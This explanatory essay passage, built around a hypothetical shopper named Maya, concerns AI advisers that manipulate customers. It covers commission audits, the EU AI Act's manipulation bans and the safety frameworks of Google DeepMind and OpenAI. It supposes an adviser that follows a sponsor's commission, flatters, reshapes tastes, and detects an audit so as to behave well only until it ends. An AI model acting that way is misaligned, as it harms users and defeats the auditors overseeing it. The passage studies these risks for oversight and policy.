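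A second adviser helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each overlooks a problem 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will overlook it 4% of the time. If they run on the same model, that figure could be as high as 20%. The second adviser also needs to work for Maya rather than for another sponsor.

Audits can find patterns that no single customer could see. Maya would need 28 years to notice that her adviser disappoints her 23% of the time instead of 20%, but an auditor could detect the difference using one weekend of data from 1,400 customers. The auditor would need to know how often an honest adviser disappoints similar customers.

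An auditor can avoid that problem by changing only the commission. Suppose the adviser recommends the course to 30% of customers when the school pays and to 20% of similar customers when it doesn't. The auditor could reliably detect that difference with about 300 customers in each group. The auditor wouldn't need to know what anyone values, because the commission doesn't make the course any more enjoyable. This test is a practical way to answer the first section's question of what the adviser would have recommended if the school had paid nothing.

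The test can't detect a bias that stays the same however much the school pays, such as a habit of flattery. A superintelligent adviser might also recognise the test and behave well until it ended. Auditors could make the test harder to recognise by changing real commissions without warning and examining the advice that real customers receive. They would need access to the company's systems, and a company with something to hide probably wouldn't grant it voluntarily.

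### The EU's rule on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans two relevant AI practices. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. The second is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect.

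The draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 also counted "known or predicted personality traits" as vulnerabilities, but the final law doesn't, so Maya's weakness for labels would probably fall outside the second ban. The first ban might cover a false label if the harm were great enough.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argue in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that the 2023 draft of the Act protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. They point out that a system could change someone's preferences now and affect her behaviour much later. The final law also refers only to behaviour.

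The three weekends of films about climbers would have this effect. Maya buys nothing during those weekends, so there is no distorted purchase to identify. If she later spends thousands of pounds on climbing, those purchases could in principle count as distorted behaviour under the law. But someone would have to trace them back to the films, and by then she might truthfully say that she loves climbing.

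Franklin and colleagues propose banning systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences. They also want the law to protect psychological traits more broadly, including how easily a person responds to nudges. This protection would apply whether a company measures the traits or infers them from data. That would bring Maya's response to labels much closer to what the law covers.

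Their proposal would close a gap, but courts would have to decide which changes in preferences count as distortions, since a good teacher also changes what people like. The word "purposefully" would exclude many harmless cases, but it might also exclude an adviser that changes Maya's tastes while trying only to make its next sale.

### Developers' thresholds for manipulation

AI companies also set their own rules. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out the capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

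If a model reaches the threshold, the company must develop safeguards, write a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) and review it internally before releasing the model. The company also recommends protecting the model from theft, though not at the highest level, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. It calls the threshold exploratory. It tests models on people, measuring how often the models use manipulation and how well it works (Google DeepMind, 2026).

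*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, says the new version is an improvement but still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, in 2025. It said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's argument that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and criticises the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be leaving persuasion to society and regulators or to its usage rules, instead of treating it as a core risk.

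OpenAI still covers harmful manipulation in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both focus on severe or political harm. An adviser that spoiled one Saturday for each of a million customers would probably not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, and this harm is very different from OpenAI's examples.

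OpenAI's rules for its models' everyday behaviour apply more directly to Maya's case. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the Model Spec of October 2026 makes human agency a core value and says models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. An adviser that followed this rule would tell Maya that her friends are free on Saturday. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version.
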